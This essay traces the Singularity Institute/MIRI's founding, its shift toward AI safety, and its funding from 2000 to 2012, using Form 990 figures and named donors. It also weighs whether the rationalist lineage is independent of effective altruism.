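# Who funded the Singularity Institute before effective altruism, and what that says about independence

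## The Singularity Institute and effective altruism: two histories and their dates

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was an American nonprofit that worked on the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who was then twenty, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out where money and effort do the most good. Its name and central organisation date from 2011. By then the institute had run for more than a decade on donations from internet entrepreneurs, programmers and, from 2006, the investor Peter Thiel.

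People still disagree about how much the institute, and the communities that grew up around it, owe to effective altruism. Part of the disagreement is about which set of dates to use.

### A nonprofit to bring about the singularity

The founders used "singularity" to mean the technological creation of an intelligence greater than the human. The word comes from physics. The institute wrote on its website, in a passage Nova (2004) copied that April in *The Singularity Institute*, that current models of the future break down once the future contains minds smarter than ours, just as current physics breaks down at the centre of a black hole. The institute also expected the process to build on itself, because the first such minds could make smarter ones.

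The idea circulated mainly among transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes them as a "fractious quasi-utopian movement" whose members expect accelerating technology to drastically change society and the human body. Yudkowsky got his start on their mailing lists. He wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, at seventeen, and in 1999 he started a list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to make the event happen. In his announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), he named the Extropians list, an older transhumanist forum, as the nearest thing it had to a parent.

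On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which proposed to build a "seed AI": a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesigns itself, using each gain in intelligence to make the next redesign better, until it passes the human level. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he saw AI as the remedy for a catastrophe rather than its cause. He thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity, and he wanted a superhuman AI in place before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology.

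The plan also called for a nonprofit, a "Singularity Institute", that would start with one or two full-time developers. Yudkowsky thought private foundation grants were the most promising source of money at first. In the long run he expected most of the funding to come from Silicon Valley millionaires. He was not counting on a broad base of small donors, since even charities that ask for small gifts typically get 80% of their funding from a few large givers.

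The Singularity Institute was founded on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a secondary chronology that draws on tax filings and archived web pages. It was first based in the Atlanta area. In April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that the institute was now a public charity, so American donors could deduct their gifts from taxable income.

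### From speed to safety

The institute's purpose began to shift almost at once. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky recalled that between 1996 and 2000 he had wanted "any superintelligence, as fast as possible". He then took up the question of how to give an AI a morality. *Making HAL Your Pal*, a Wired profile (McCullagh, 2001), reported in April 2001 that Yudkowsky had spent the previous eight months writing an essay on the subject, which puts the start around August 2000, within weeks of the institute's founding.

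The essay grew into a book-length work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which set out the design features that would make an artificial mind benevolent. "Friendly AI" became the institute's technical term, and KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) defines it as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity.

Yudkowsky wrote about the danger of AI before he slowed his plans to build it. By his own account, he at first treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan, and in 2001 he still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated his change of course to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals, saw that they could have killed everyone had they worked, and decided that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code.

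He wrote these recollections to teach readers a lesson about changing one's mind, so they may make the turning point seem tidier than it was. Documents from 2004 show both the old aim and the new one. In April of that year, the institute's website still described it as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". A month later, its new executive director, Emerson (2004), told supporters in its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, that the institute meant to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence, had two confirmed members of a development team and was looking for more. He also said it would not begin any project that might threaten humanity's survival until someone had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity.

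The institute's tax returns show the same shift, but more slowly. American charities must state their main purpose each year on Form 990, a public tax return. According to Timelines, the institute's stated purpose for 2000 to 2006 was the creation of "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 it added support for a research community working on safe AI. From 2010 its stated purpose was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI and, more broadly, to "improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". Charities fill in the form after the year has ended, so the word "Friendly" in the earliest returns is weak evidence of what the founders intended in July 2000. The later changes are better evidence, and they consistently move away from building AI and towards research and protection.

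### Silicon Valley, the Summits and the blogs

In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area. It explained on its news page that the move would help it "stay in better contact with donors" and find collaborators, as quoted in an Alignment Forum note on the region's history.

Fifteen months later, on 13 May 2006, the institute and Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program held the first Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky (2006) announced to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford*. Not all the speakers were believers; they included the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. The summit became an annual conference, held in and around San Francisco in most years and in New York in 2009 and 2011. The second drew about 600 people, Reason (2007) reported. Accounts of who started the summit differ slightly.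 In *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, the organisers credited Emerson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Thiel, but by 2012 the official account no longer included Emerson.

A readership also grew in these years. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed extremely bright programmers, and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book on rationality. The book took the form of posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote there at great length about how people reason badly and how they might do better. In February 2009 he used those posts to seed a new site, LessWrong, where readers could also publish. He finished the series, now known as the Sequences, that April.

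The people who gathered around the two sites are the rationalist community. Cato Unbound's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* fairly describes LessWrong as a community that seeks "to develop the art of human rationality" with the help of mathematical models and brain science. Many of its members also share the institute's worry about AI, which is unsurprising given who wrote the founding texts and why. But the community and the institute are separate and began at different times, and confusing them can lead to mistakes about who came first.

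In 2012 the institute narrowed its focus. It handed its rationality training to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, whose name it made public that May. In December it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley teaching organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. Singularity University (2012) announced that the sale included the "Singularity Institute" brand and the singularity.org web address. The institute planned to spend the proceeds on technical research. Because it had sold its name, it needed a new one, and on 30 January 2013 it became MIRI. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had said they felt awkward about working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and that the new name suited an organisation that now did little besides research.

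### Dating effective altruism

The Singularity Institute was founded on 27 July 2000, but effective altruism has no single founding date. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, divides it into an intellectual project, working out how to do the most good with given resources, and a practical one, acting on the answer. By his account, the ideas, the organisations and the name arrived at different times.

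The moral idea behind effective altruism came first. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) that people ought to prevent great suffering when they can do so with little sacrifice. MacAskill remarks that Singer's views had existed for decades before an organisation got large numbers of people to take them seriously.

The organisations were founded between 2007 and 2011. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked in finance, started GiveWell in New York in 2007 to find out which charities achieve the most per dollar and publish the reasoning. In 2009 the philosopher Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can in Oxford with MacAskill's help. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income, for life, to the charities they believe most cost-effective, and 64 people had joined by the end of the first year. 80,000 Hours began advising people on careers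 in 2011. None of the three called itself an effective altruist organisation when it began, because nobody yet used the phrase that way.

The term "effective altruism" came from a vote on what to call a charity. In the second half of 2011, the two Oxford groups wanted to hire staff, and to do so they needed a charity that would oversee them both. MacAskill (2014), in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, recalled that choosing the name took a "painfully long" time. The words considered included "rational", "optimal" and "high impact". Seventeen people voted, and "Centre for Effective Altruism" won. MacAskill dates the vote to 3 December 2011, while Timelines' *Timeline of effective altruism* gives 5 December. The organisers had meant the centre to be a legal shell with no public face, and they adopted no official definition of the term.

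It took more than a year to catch on. In March 2012 Jeff Kaufman, in *A Name for a Movement?*, listed eight names then in use for the same loose movement and leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving" himself. He added a note in February 2013 that the community seemed to have settled on "Effective Altruism". (The two words had occasionally appeared together before, including on a wiki page from 2003 in Yudkowsky's own circle.)

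### Three orders of precedence

The Singularity Institute is seven years older than GiveWell, nine years older than Giving What We Can and eleven years older than the Centre for Effective Altruism. The rationalist community has much less of a lead over effective altruism. Overcoming Bias started only shortly before GiveWell, and LessWrong and Giving What We Can both began in 2009.

The answer is less clear for ideas. Singer's essay is from 1972, and Reason reported that Yudkowsky traced the idea of a singularity to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge in the 1970s, so both movements' ideas are older than any of their institutions. The narrower idea that a donor might do the most good by funding work on dangerous AI was current around the institute before GiveWell opened; the 2004 bulletin already offered supporters a chance at "rational philanthropy".

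The name "Singularity Institute" is eleven years older than the term "effective altruism" in its present sense, but the institute's later name, "MIRI", is a year younger than the term.

| Year | Singularity Institute and rationalist community | Effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | | Singer publishes "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" |
| 1996 | Yudkowsky writes "Staring into the Singularity" | |
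| 2000 | Founding of the Singularity Institute (July) | |
| 2001 | Tax-exempt status (April); *Creating Friendly AI* (June) | |
| 2005 | Move to the Bay Area (February) | |
| 2006 | First Singularity Summit (May); Overcoming Bias (November) | |
| 2007 | | GiveWell |
| 2009 | LessWrong (February) | Giving What We Can |
| 2011 | | 80,000 Hours; vote on the name "Centre for Effective Altruism" (December) |
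| 2012 | Last Summit under the institute (October); sale of Summit and name (December) | "Effective altruism" still one label among several (March) |
| 2013 | New name, MIRI (January) | "Effective altruism" now the usual label (February) |

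## The claim of independence and what would test it

One could argue from these dates that the rationalist lineage, meaning the people and organisations descending from the Singularity Institute, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, owes nothing to effective altruism. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The institute had founders, staff and donors before effective altruism existed.
2. Whatever begins without a movement does not owe its existence to that movement.
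3. So the rationalist lineage is independent of effective altruism.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this form, though different people tend to make parts of it in histories and forum disputes. Writers who stress that the rationalists came first are mostly explaining how effective altruism grew out of them. Those who insist that the two are separate mostly cite recent quarrels and funding decisions, and hardly mention the founding dates.

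### Independence at the start and independence now

The first premise is true if one goes by organisations. The second is ambiguous, because an organisation can "owe its existence" to the people who started it or to those who keep it going. Premise 2 is plausible only in the first sense, so it doesn't support a conclusion about the present.

Suppose two sisters open a bakery in 2000 with their savings and a loan from an aunt. A supermarket chain comes to town in 2009 and buys the bakery in 2014. The sisters can still truthfully say that they started without the chain, but they will now stop baking rye bread if the chain wants them to. If the chain had instead lent them the money for their first oven, and they had since repaid it and found other customers, they would have started out dependent and become independent.

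Nobody can buy a charity like this, so a closer comparison is a bakery that the sisters still own but that sells two-thirds of its bread to the chain. They are free to refuse an order, but how fast they could find other buyers determines whether they can afford to.

There are two kinds of independence. Independence of origin means having begun without the other movement's money, people or ideas. Present independence means being able to survive and set one's own course today without the other movement's money, people or approval. Independence of origin implies present independence only if the rationalists have not come to depend on effective altruism since, which is the point in dispute.

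Founding dates can rule out grants from organisations that did not yet exist, but they do not fully settle whether the Singularity Institute and effective altruism had independent origins. People can share ideas, friends and mailing lists for years before anyone names a movement, so the institute could predate effective altruism and still have grown out of the same community.

The argument also extends from one nonprofit to a lineage, and parts of that lineage, such as LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, did not come first.

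Finally, dependence can be one-sided. Effective altruists might owe a great deal to the rationalists while the rationalists owe them nothing, or the reverse.

### People who keep the two apart

Some of the clearest recent statements that rationalists are separate from effective altruists come from people inside rationalist organisations. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI and posts in his own name, argued in 2026 with the blogger Scott Alexander over what effective altruists had done about AI. Bensinger thought their net effect on the danger was probably positive, though he was highly uncertain. He objected to Anthropic, the AI company, and to how closely effective altruists had tied themselves to it. He particularly blamed Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. He wrote about effective altruists as a group whose record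 he could judge from outside. Alexander, also a rationalist, took their side, so the disagreement was not simply between rationalists and effective altruists.

The leadership of Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, has gone further in forum debates, arguing that Lightcone and MIRI share no real power base with the effective altruists who work on AI in Berkeley, and that Open Philanthropy may no longer fund Lightcone at all. It also conceded that "a shared power base" would have been a better description a few years earlier, before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. On this account, the two groups are separate because they split in recent years, not because the institute is older than effective altruism.

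A critic in the same debate was unconvinced, and compared the claim to an Episcopalian telling a Muslim neighbour that he has nothing to do with the Baptists. The differences look large to insiders, but an outsider sees two groups with many of the same friends, aims and donors.

Lightcone's finances give some support to both of them. An answer on Lightcone's behalf in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* named its main funders as Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and, in 2022, the FTX Future Fund. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also lent about $16 million for a hotel. Lightcone has since lost two of those three funders but stayed open, which is better evidence of present independence than any founding date. But the donors do not divide neatly into two camps. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main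 backer, as joint sources of many of its 2026 grants, including $65,000 and $435,000 for a research programme at MIRI.

Some effective altruists also distinguish their movement from LessWrong. An organiser of early meetups in Boston recalled in *EA cares too little for accuracy or what’s really important* that she went to LessWrong gatherings because it was fun to toss ideas around, but hosted effective altruism meetups because she believed the movement was saving lives. After she had children, she kept up the effective altruism meetups and dropped the LessWrong ones. But she also wrote that LessWrong had been one of the best places to discuss such ideas "before EA even had a name", and that she learned reasoning skills from the people there.

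### Histories that count the rationalists as a root

Effective altruism's own historians mostly include the rationalists in the movement's history. In a podcast interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), MacAskill called effective altruism "the confluence of 3 different movements": GiveWell, LessWrong, and Giving What We Can. He himself came to it through Peter Singer's arguments. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* is vaguer, and traces the movement to older theories and communities "related to doing good and rationality".

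Anthis (2022), in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, goes further than MacAskill and names the Singularity Institute itself. Anthis, who took part in the movement from its early days, describes at least four "distinct but overlapping" communities that converged between 2008 and 2012. In order of founding, the four are the institute and LessWrong; GiveWell and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures; Felicifia, a utilitarian discussion forum; and the Oxford organisations. Anthis thinks the four had fully come together by February 2013, when Singer gave a TED talk on effective altruism.

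If Anthis is right, premise 1 is true but doesn't support the argument, because the institute preceded effective altruism as one of its sources. The most concrete evidence of overlap is Felicifia, a forum whose active members from 2008 included MacAskill, Toby Ord, Carl Shulman and Sam Bankman-Fried, who later founded FTX. But the institute was already eight years old in 2008, so the forum is little help in identifying who paid for the institute's early work. Anthis also warns that the history is not meant to be comprehensive, and that it is extremely difficult to judge which groups the movement could not have done without.

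The word "distinct" deserves as much weight as "overlapping". Timelines credits Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute from 2011 to 2015, with improving its relations with "the nascent effective altruism community", which implies that the institute and the community were not the same group.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) makes a similar division. It traces AI safety to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky" and then describes effective altruism as a heavy influence on the field's later course. The remark comes from the paper's background section and has no archival work behind it, but it shows how easily someone can accept that the rationalists came first and deny that they stayed independent.

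### The TESCREAL thesis

Other critics doubt that the two were ever separate. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made this case in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of our actions matter most. On its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says the paper's main thesis is that the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence go back to Anglo-American eugenics.

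In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a live discussion, Torres said the acronym TESCREAL began as a way to save space, because Torres and Gebru kept having to list the affiliations of the people they wrote about. Bostrom, for instance, was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement and helped to found longtermism, and his Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres called the movements together "kind of a cohesive entity" running from the late 1980s to the present. Gebru said they used one acronym because the people involved "all go to the same conferences" and belong to each other's movements.

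The charge is also about money. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, lists Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, among the shared funders. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, another guide to the paper, puts Thiel, Tallinn and Buterin under rationalism. In the discussion, Gebru added Elon Musk, who she said had funded the AI company DeepMind, as had Thiel, and Bankman-Fried, a large investor in Anthropic.

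Most of these examples are too late to show how the institute began. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and Anthropic in 2021. Gebru also recalled being told, more than ten years earlier, that Thiel had given the keynote at an effective altruism conference. This account is second-hand, and even if correct, it shows contact around the time the movement got its name, but Thiel had been giving to the institute since 2006. To show that a single cluster existed from the beginning, Gebru and Torres would need to identify donors who supported both sides before about 2010.

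Torres also described effective altruism as roughly what happens when rationalists turn from optimising their reasoning to optimising their morality. This fits some people, but not MacAskill, who came to effective altruism through Singer, or GiveWell's founders, who were comparing charities before LessWrong existed.

The most detailed reply is Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan grants that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely notice, for example that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. They could not have that argument without common ground. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. But Brennan argues that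 Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

I find Brennan persuasive on belief.

 

But that reply doesn't address the conferences or the donors. Two groups can disagree about transhumanism and still depend on the same few rich people.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, still repeats the thesis and describes AI safety researchers as a community with shared methods and "overlapping funding networks". Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, writes of a single "twenty-five-year-old internet subculture" whose alumni staff the AI laboratories, the safety institutes and the philanthropies. That dates the subculture to about 2001, close to the institute's founding. On Duncan's account, the early start is no defence because it makes the rationalists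 the source of the whole network.

### Four hypotheses

These positions reduce to four hypotheses about what happened, and each should leave different evidence in the records. In the table, "movement money" means gifts from organizations that call themselves effective altruist or were founded on effective altruist principles.

| Hypothesis | Tax records | Donor lists | Testimony | Surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
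| Separate throughout | Steady income with no movement money in any year | Few names in common with effective altruist charities, early or late | Donors explain their gifts without reference to effective altruism, even after 2012 | Small overlap in membership every year |
| Separate, then fused | No movement money at first, then a growing share of income | Technology donors first, effective altruists later | Early donors came through transhumanism, the Summits or the blogs; later ones came through effective altruism | Overlap grows over time |
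| One milieu from the start | The same foundations support the institute and the first effective altruist groups | Many of the same people on both sides by 2007 to 2009 | Donors talk about the most good per dollar before the movement has a name | Large overlap in the earliest surveys, especially among long-standing members |
| Effective altruism depends on the rationalists for its concern with AI | Movement funders give nothing for AI until they have dealt with rationalists | The first effective altruist gifts for AI go to the institute | Effective altruists credit Yudkowsky or LessWrong with persuading them | Those who put AI first come disproportionately through LessWrong |

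The last hypothesis is about who persuaded whom. It can be true alongside fusion or a common milieu, and only strict separation rules it out.

The institute's returns for 2000 to 2006 are some of the most accessible evidence, but they are nearly useless for choosing between the four hypotheses. There was no movement grantmaker before 2007, so all four predict that these returns will contain no movement money. An American charity's public return also gives total donations without the donors' names, though private foundations must list the grants they make. For the early years, donor lists matter more than totals. If a number of people gave both to the institute and to GiveWell in GiveWell's first two years, that would be strong evidence for a common milieu.

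Testimony can reach further back, but its date matters. Someone who gave in 2004 and explained the gift in 2014 had ten years to pick up effective altruist vocabulary, so a statement from 2004 is better evidence. The institute's own bulletin from that year used the phrase "rational philanthropy", which supports the idea of a common milieu, although a fundraiser's phrase is weak evidence of what donors had in mind.

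Surveys of LessWrong's readers can trace a later merger of the two circles, but they cannot measure how far the circles overlapped in 2003, because LessWrong did not exist yet. A quarrel between the circles in 2026 would not disprove a merger in 2014, since groups that merge can split again.

Bostrom complicates the hypothesis about AI. MacAskill has recalled sitting through five-hour seminars on superintelligence at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and he has also recalled Ord arguing with LessWrong users over whether Giving What We Can was right to focus on global health. Oxford's effective altruists therefore had at least two sources for the worry about AI. To show that they depended on the rationalists, one would have to show that LessWrong or the Singularity Institute persuaded people whom Bostrom had not. Even that would not separate the sources completely, because Yudkowsky's first mailing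 list came out of the same Extropian circles that Bostrom had belonged to in the 1990s.

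## What the tax filings show, 2000 to 2012

The most complete figures on the institute's income come from its annual returns on Form 990. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), called the form its "primary tool for gathering information about tax-exempt organizations" in *2009 Form 990* (2010). Because the form exists to enforce tax law, it provides good information on totals but little on individual donors.

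### What the form discloses about donors

A charity reports its revenue by type: gifts, programme income such as conference tickets, investment income and proceeds from selling assets. It also reports its spending, its officers' pay and what it had left at the end of the year.

Two attachments on the IRS's 2010 list of schedules concern donors, Schedule A ("Public Charity Status and Public Support") and Schedule B ("Schedule of Contributors"). On Schedule B a charity names its large donors, generally those who gave at least $5,000 in the year, while a $50 gift is included only in the total. The IRS sees the names, but a public charity may remove them from the public copy.

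Private foundations must list their grants, but a personal cheque leaves no such record. According to Timelines, the institute described itself on its website in its early years as "funded solely by individual donors".

### Revenue by year

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* links to the returns for every year from 2000 to 2022. The investigative newsroom ProPublica also hosts the returns from 2001 onwards, but its page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, has extracted figures only for 2010 onwards. In the table, "not extracted" marks a year whose return is online without such figures. The figures for years before 2010 come from people who read the returns or, where marked "inferred", from arithmetic explained below.

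| Year | Form | Total revenue | Gifts | Summit and other programme income | Asset sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 990-EZ | under $100,000 (inferred) | not extracted | not extracted | not extracted |
| 2001 | not extracted | not extracted | not extracted | not extracted | not extracted |
| 2002–2004 | 990-EZ | under $100,000 a year (inferred) | not extracted | none | not extracted |
| 2005 | 990 | at least $133,000 (inferred) | not extracted | none | not extracted |
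| 2006 | 990 | not extracted | not extracted | none | not extracted |
| 2007 | 990 | at least $323,000 (inferred) | at least $323,000 | some; not extracted | not extracted |
| 2008 | 990-EZ | about $426,000 | not extracted | not extracted | not extracted |
| 2009 | 990 | about $628,000 | $432,139 | $194,686 | not extracted |
| 2010 | 990 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $0 |
| 2011 | 990 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $0 |
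| 2012 | 990 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $332,324 |

The ceiling for the earliest years follows from the type of form. Small charities may file a shorter return, Form 990-EZ. A charity with $250,000 or more in assets could not use the IRS's *Form 990-EZ* (2003), and in those years its gross receipts also had to be below $100,000. The institute filed the short form for 2000 and for 2002 to 2004, so it was taking in less than $100,000 a year. (It used the short form again for 2008 because the IRS had temporarily raised the limit on receipts to $1 million.)

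The 2005 revenue figure is a minimum. The institute had about $32,450 at the end of 2004 and reported $165,284 at the end of 2005, so it must have taken in about $133,000 or more that year. The reported balance was wrong, apparently because the institute had left out about $70,000 of programme costs, but correcting for those costs doesn't lower the minimum for revenue. Income had therefore begun to grow in the year before Thiel's first full year as a donor, although some of the 2005 money may have arrived in the last days of December, after he had offered to match other people's gifts.

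The totals for 2008 and 2009 come second-hand from *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, a LessWrong post that compared the institute with Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which had about $711,000 for the year to October 2009. The institute's 2009 total is well supported. The gifts and programme income on that year's return add up to $626,825, and the institute's chief operating officer separately gave its gross receipts as $631,794. Gross receipts can include money that a charity later offsets against costs, so a gap of a few thousand dollars is not a concern.

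### Gifts, tickets and the sale of the Summit

Between 2010 and 2012 the institute's revenue rose by 79%, but gifts rose by only 33%. Gifts fell by 12% in 2011, but conference income offset the fall. Over the three years, gifts made up 69% of revenue, programme income 21% and asset sales nearly 10%.

Gifts are the main evidence of who paid for the institute's research, because the Singularity Summit earned little more than it cost to run. The $158,891 of programme income for 2010 came from ticket buyers and sponsors, and most of it was spent on the event. Staff told Karnofsky of GiveWell in February 2011 that the Summit was only slightly "revenue-positive".

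The institute received a windfall of $332,324 from asset sales in 2012. ProPublica's summary does not identify the asset, but the most likely source is the sale of the Summit and the institute's brand that December, since nothing else the institute is known to have owned would have sold for that much. The 2013 return has a similar entry for $365,806, which would fit a sale paid for in two stages. If both entries belong to the sale, the institute got about $698,000 for its conference and its name, more than it received in gifts in all of 2011. None of this money came from donors, including effective altruists.

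### Brandon Reinhart reads the returns

The fullest account of the earlier returns is *SIAI—An Examination*, by Brandon Reinhart (2011), a LessWrong reader who was trying to decide whether to donate. ("SIAI" was the usual abbreviation for the institute.) He worked through the filings for 2002 to 2009 and put the figures in a spreadsheet. He had no connection with the institute and had not yet given it anything, though he had pledged to pay for someone to attend one of its rationality camps.

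He had assumed that the institute's support came from small donors, mostly futurism enthusiasts and rationalists of modest means. He found that Thiel and several other large donors supplied most of its revenue, and wrote that he "must have been out to lunch" when he made the prediction. The finding is more credible because it contradicted his expectations. His praise for the institute's efficiency deserves more caution because he talked himself into donating as he wrote. MIRI's *Top Contributors* now lists his donations at $50,050.

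He also made mistakes, and corrected them in public. An earlier draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), overstated Yudkowsky's pay for 2009 by counting some of it twice, once under officers' compensation and again under the cost of a programme. Yudkowsky objected in the comments. He explained that even the $95,550 listed on the return as his compensation was too high, because the payroll company had put his pay for January 2010 into the previous tax year. Figures on a Form 990 can mislead even a careful reader, especially when a chart combines several of them.

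#### The grants that paid Yudkowsky

In the early years the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants. Reinhart dates the grants to 2002–2004 in one passage and 2002–2005 in another. From 2006 the institute reported all its officers' pay as salary. Reinhart also noticed a statement in the returns that, because Yudkowsky was an officer of the charity awarding the grants, no public funds had gone into them.

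In November 2002 Brian Atkins announced that he and Sabine could no longer support the institute because of a series of personal financial problems. Yudkowsky (2002) then wrote in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* that he was losing $24,000 a year and free housing on property the couple owned. He thought it would take about $32,000 a year to replace both. Because he was also a director, the institute had made a rule that it could pay him only from gifts that donors had specifically released to the fellowship. Another major donor had covered the next four months.

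At the end of 2002 the institute's main research programme consisted of Yudkowsky alone, and he had depended on one couple, the Atkinses, for his living. The institute later described the Atkinses as internet entrepreneurs, so they were technology donors like Thiel, though on a far smaller scale. Yudkowsky considered applying to foundations but thought most of them were too slow, too narrow or too afraid of looking foolish. He thought individuals were the most likely source of money. There was no effective altruist organisation to apply to yet. In 2004 the institute was still raising money for what *The SIAI Voice* (2004) called a "subsistence salary".

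#### Three donors in 2007

Reinhart dates the lasting rise in donations to 2006 and attributes it to new large donors. His main example is 2007, when three people gave $323,000 between them:

- Peter Thiel: $125,000
- Robert Zahra: $123,000
- Brian Cartmell: $75,000

He wrote that these gifts made up most of the year's donations. If "most" means more than half, the institute received between $323,000 and $646,000 in gifts that year, and Thiel gave between 19% and 39% of it. Zahra gave almost exactly as much as Thiel.

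Reinhart could name these donors because, according to *SIAI Fundraising*, the 2009 return disclosed "excess donations" for 2006 to 2009. That disclosure is slightly surprising, since the phrase suggests a list that charities use to work out how much of their support comes from the public, and which they normally keep in their own files. The figures are probably whole gifts rather than only the part of each gift above some threshold, because the sums for Thiel and Cartmell are round, and a gift with a percentage deducted would rarely come to exactly $75,000. Reinhart learned of Thiel's 2006 donation by asking the institute, not from the returns.

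Later donor lists would not have filled the gap, because MIRI names only contributors who wish to be recognised. Cartmell is listed, with a lifetime total of $146,700, but the list omits the Atkinses, the couple who paid for the institute's first years, and Zahra, one of its two largest known donors of 2007.

These names support the view that the institute arose independently of effective altruism. A few wealthy individuals funded its first real growth, when GiveWell had only just opened. But the institute was not independent of its donors. It had earlier depended on the Atkinses, and when they ran into trouble, Yudkowsky had four months of funding left. By 2007 it had more money but still relied on a handful of people.

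#### The theft of 2009

In 2009 the institute reported the theft of $118,803, equal to 27% of that year's gifts. In its return, as quoted by Timelines, the institute attributed the loss to a contractor and dated its discovery to November. It later said that two former employees had taken the money. Amy Willey Labenz, an intern, uncovered the theft, and the institute hired her the next month as its chief compliance officer. In 2012 the institute won court judgments requiring both people to repay everything, though by July of that year it had recovered only several thousand dollars.

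Readers of Reinhart's post wanted to know how a small charity could lose so much without noticing. One commenter replied that board members could now watch the bank accounts online and reviewed the transactions at monthly meetings. The commenter added that the board had changed a good deal and consisted of "three major recent donors" along with Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, the institute's president. If that is right, donors held three of the five seats and could overrule the founder by voting together, as well as threaten to stop giving. That voting power is at least as important as the size of the gifts for understanding who could set the institute's course around 2011.

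### How much came from Thiel

In February 2011 staff told Karnofsky that the institute had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, of which $250,000 came from Thiel. That would make his share between 36% and 50%.

The true figure was probably lower. Both sides agreed to publish the numbers as rough estimates, and the 2010 return shows that the staff's total was too small. The institute's revenue that year was $914,898. The choice of denominator makes some difference:

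| Thiel's $250,000 as a share of | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's low estimate for the past year | $500,000 | 50% |
| Staff's high estimate for the past year | $700,000 | 36% |
| Gifts on the 2010 return | $756,002 | 33% |
| All revenue on the 2010 return | $914,898 | 27% |

The $250,000 is best compared with gifts alone, because most of the other revenue was spent on the Summit. A third of gifts is therefore a reasonable estimate for 2010, provided that the whole amount arrived within the calendar year.

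MIRI puts the Thiel Foundation's total at $1,627,000 but does not break it down by year. According to Timelines, Thiel's support ran from 2006 to 2015, so an unknown part of the total came after 2012. Only three gifts have a known date and size: $100,000 he put up to match other donations in the winter of 2005–06, $125,000 in 2007 and $250,000 in 2010. Together they come to $475,000, or 29% of the listed total.

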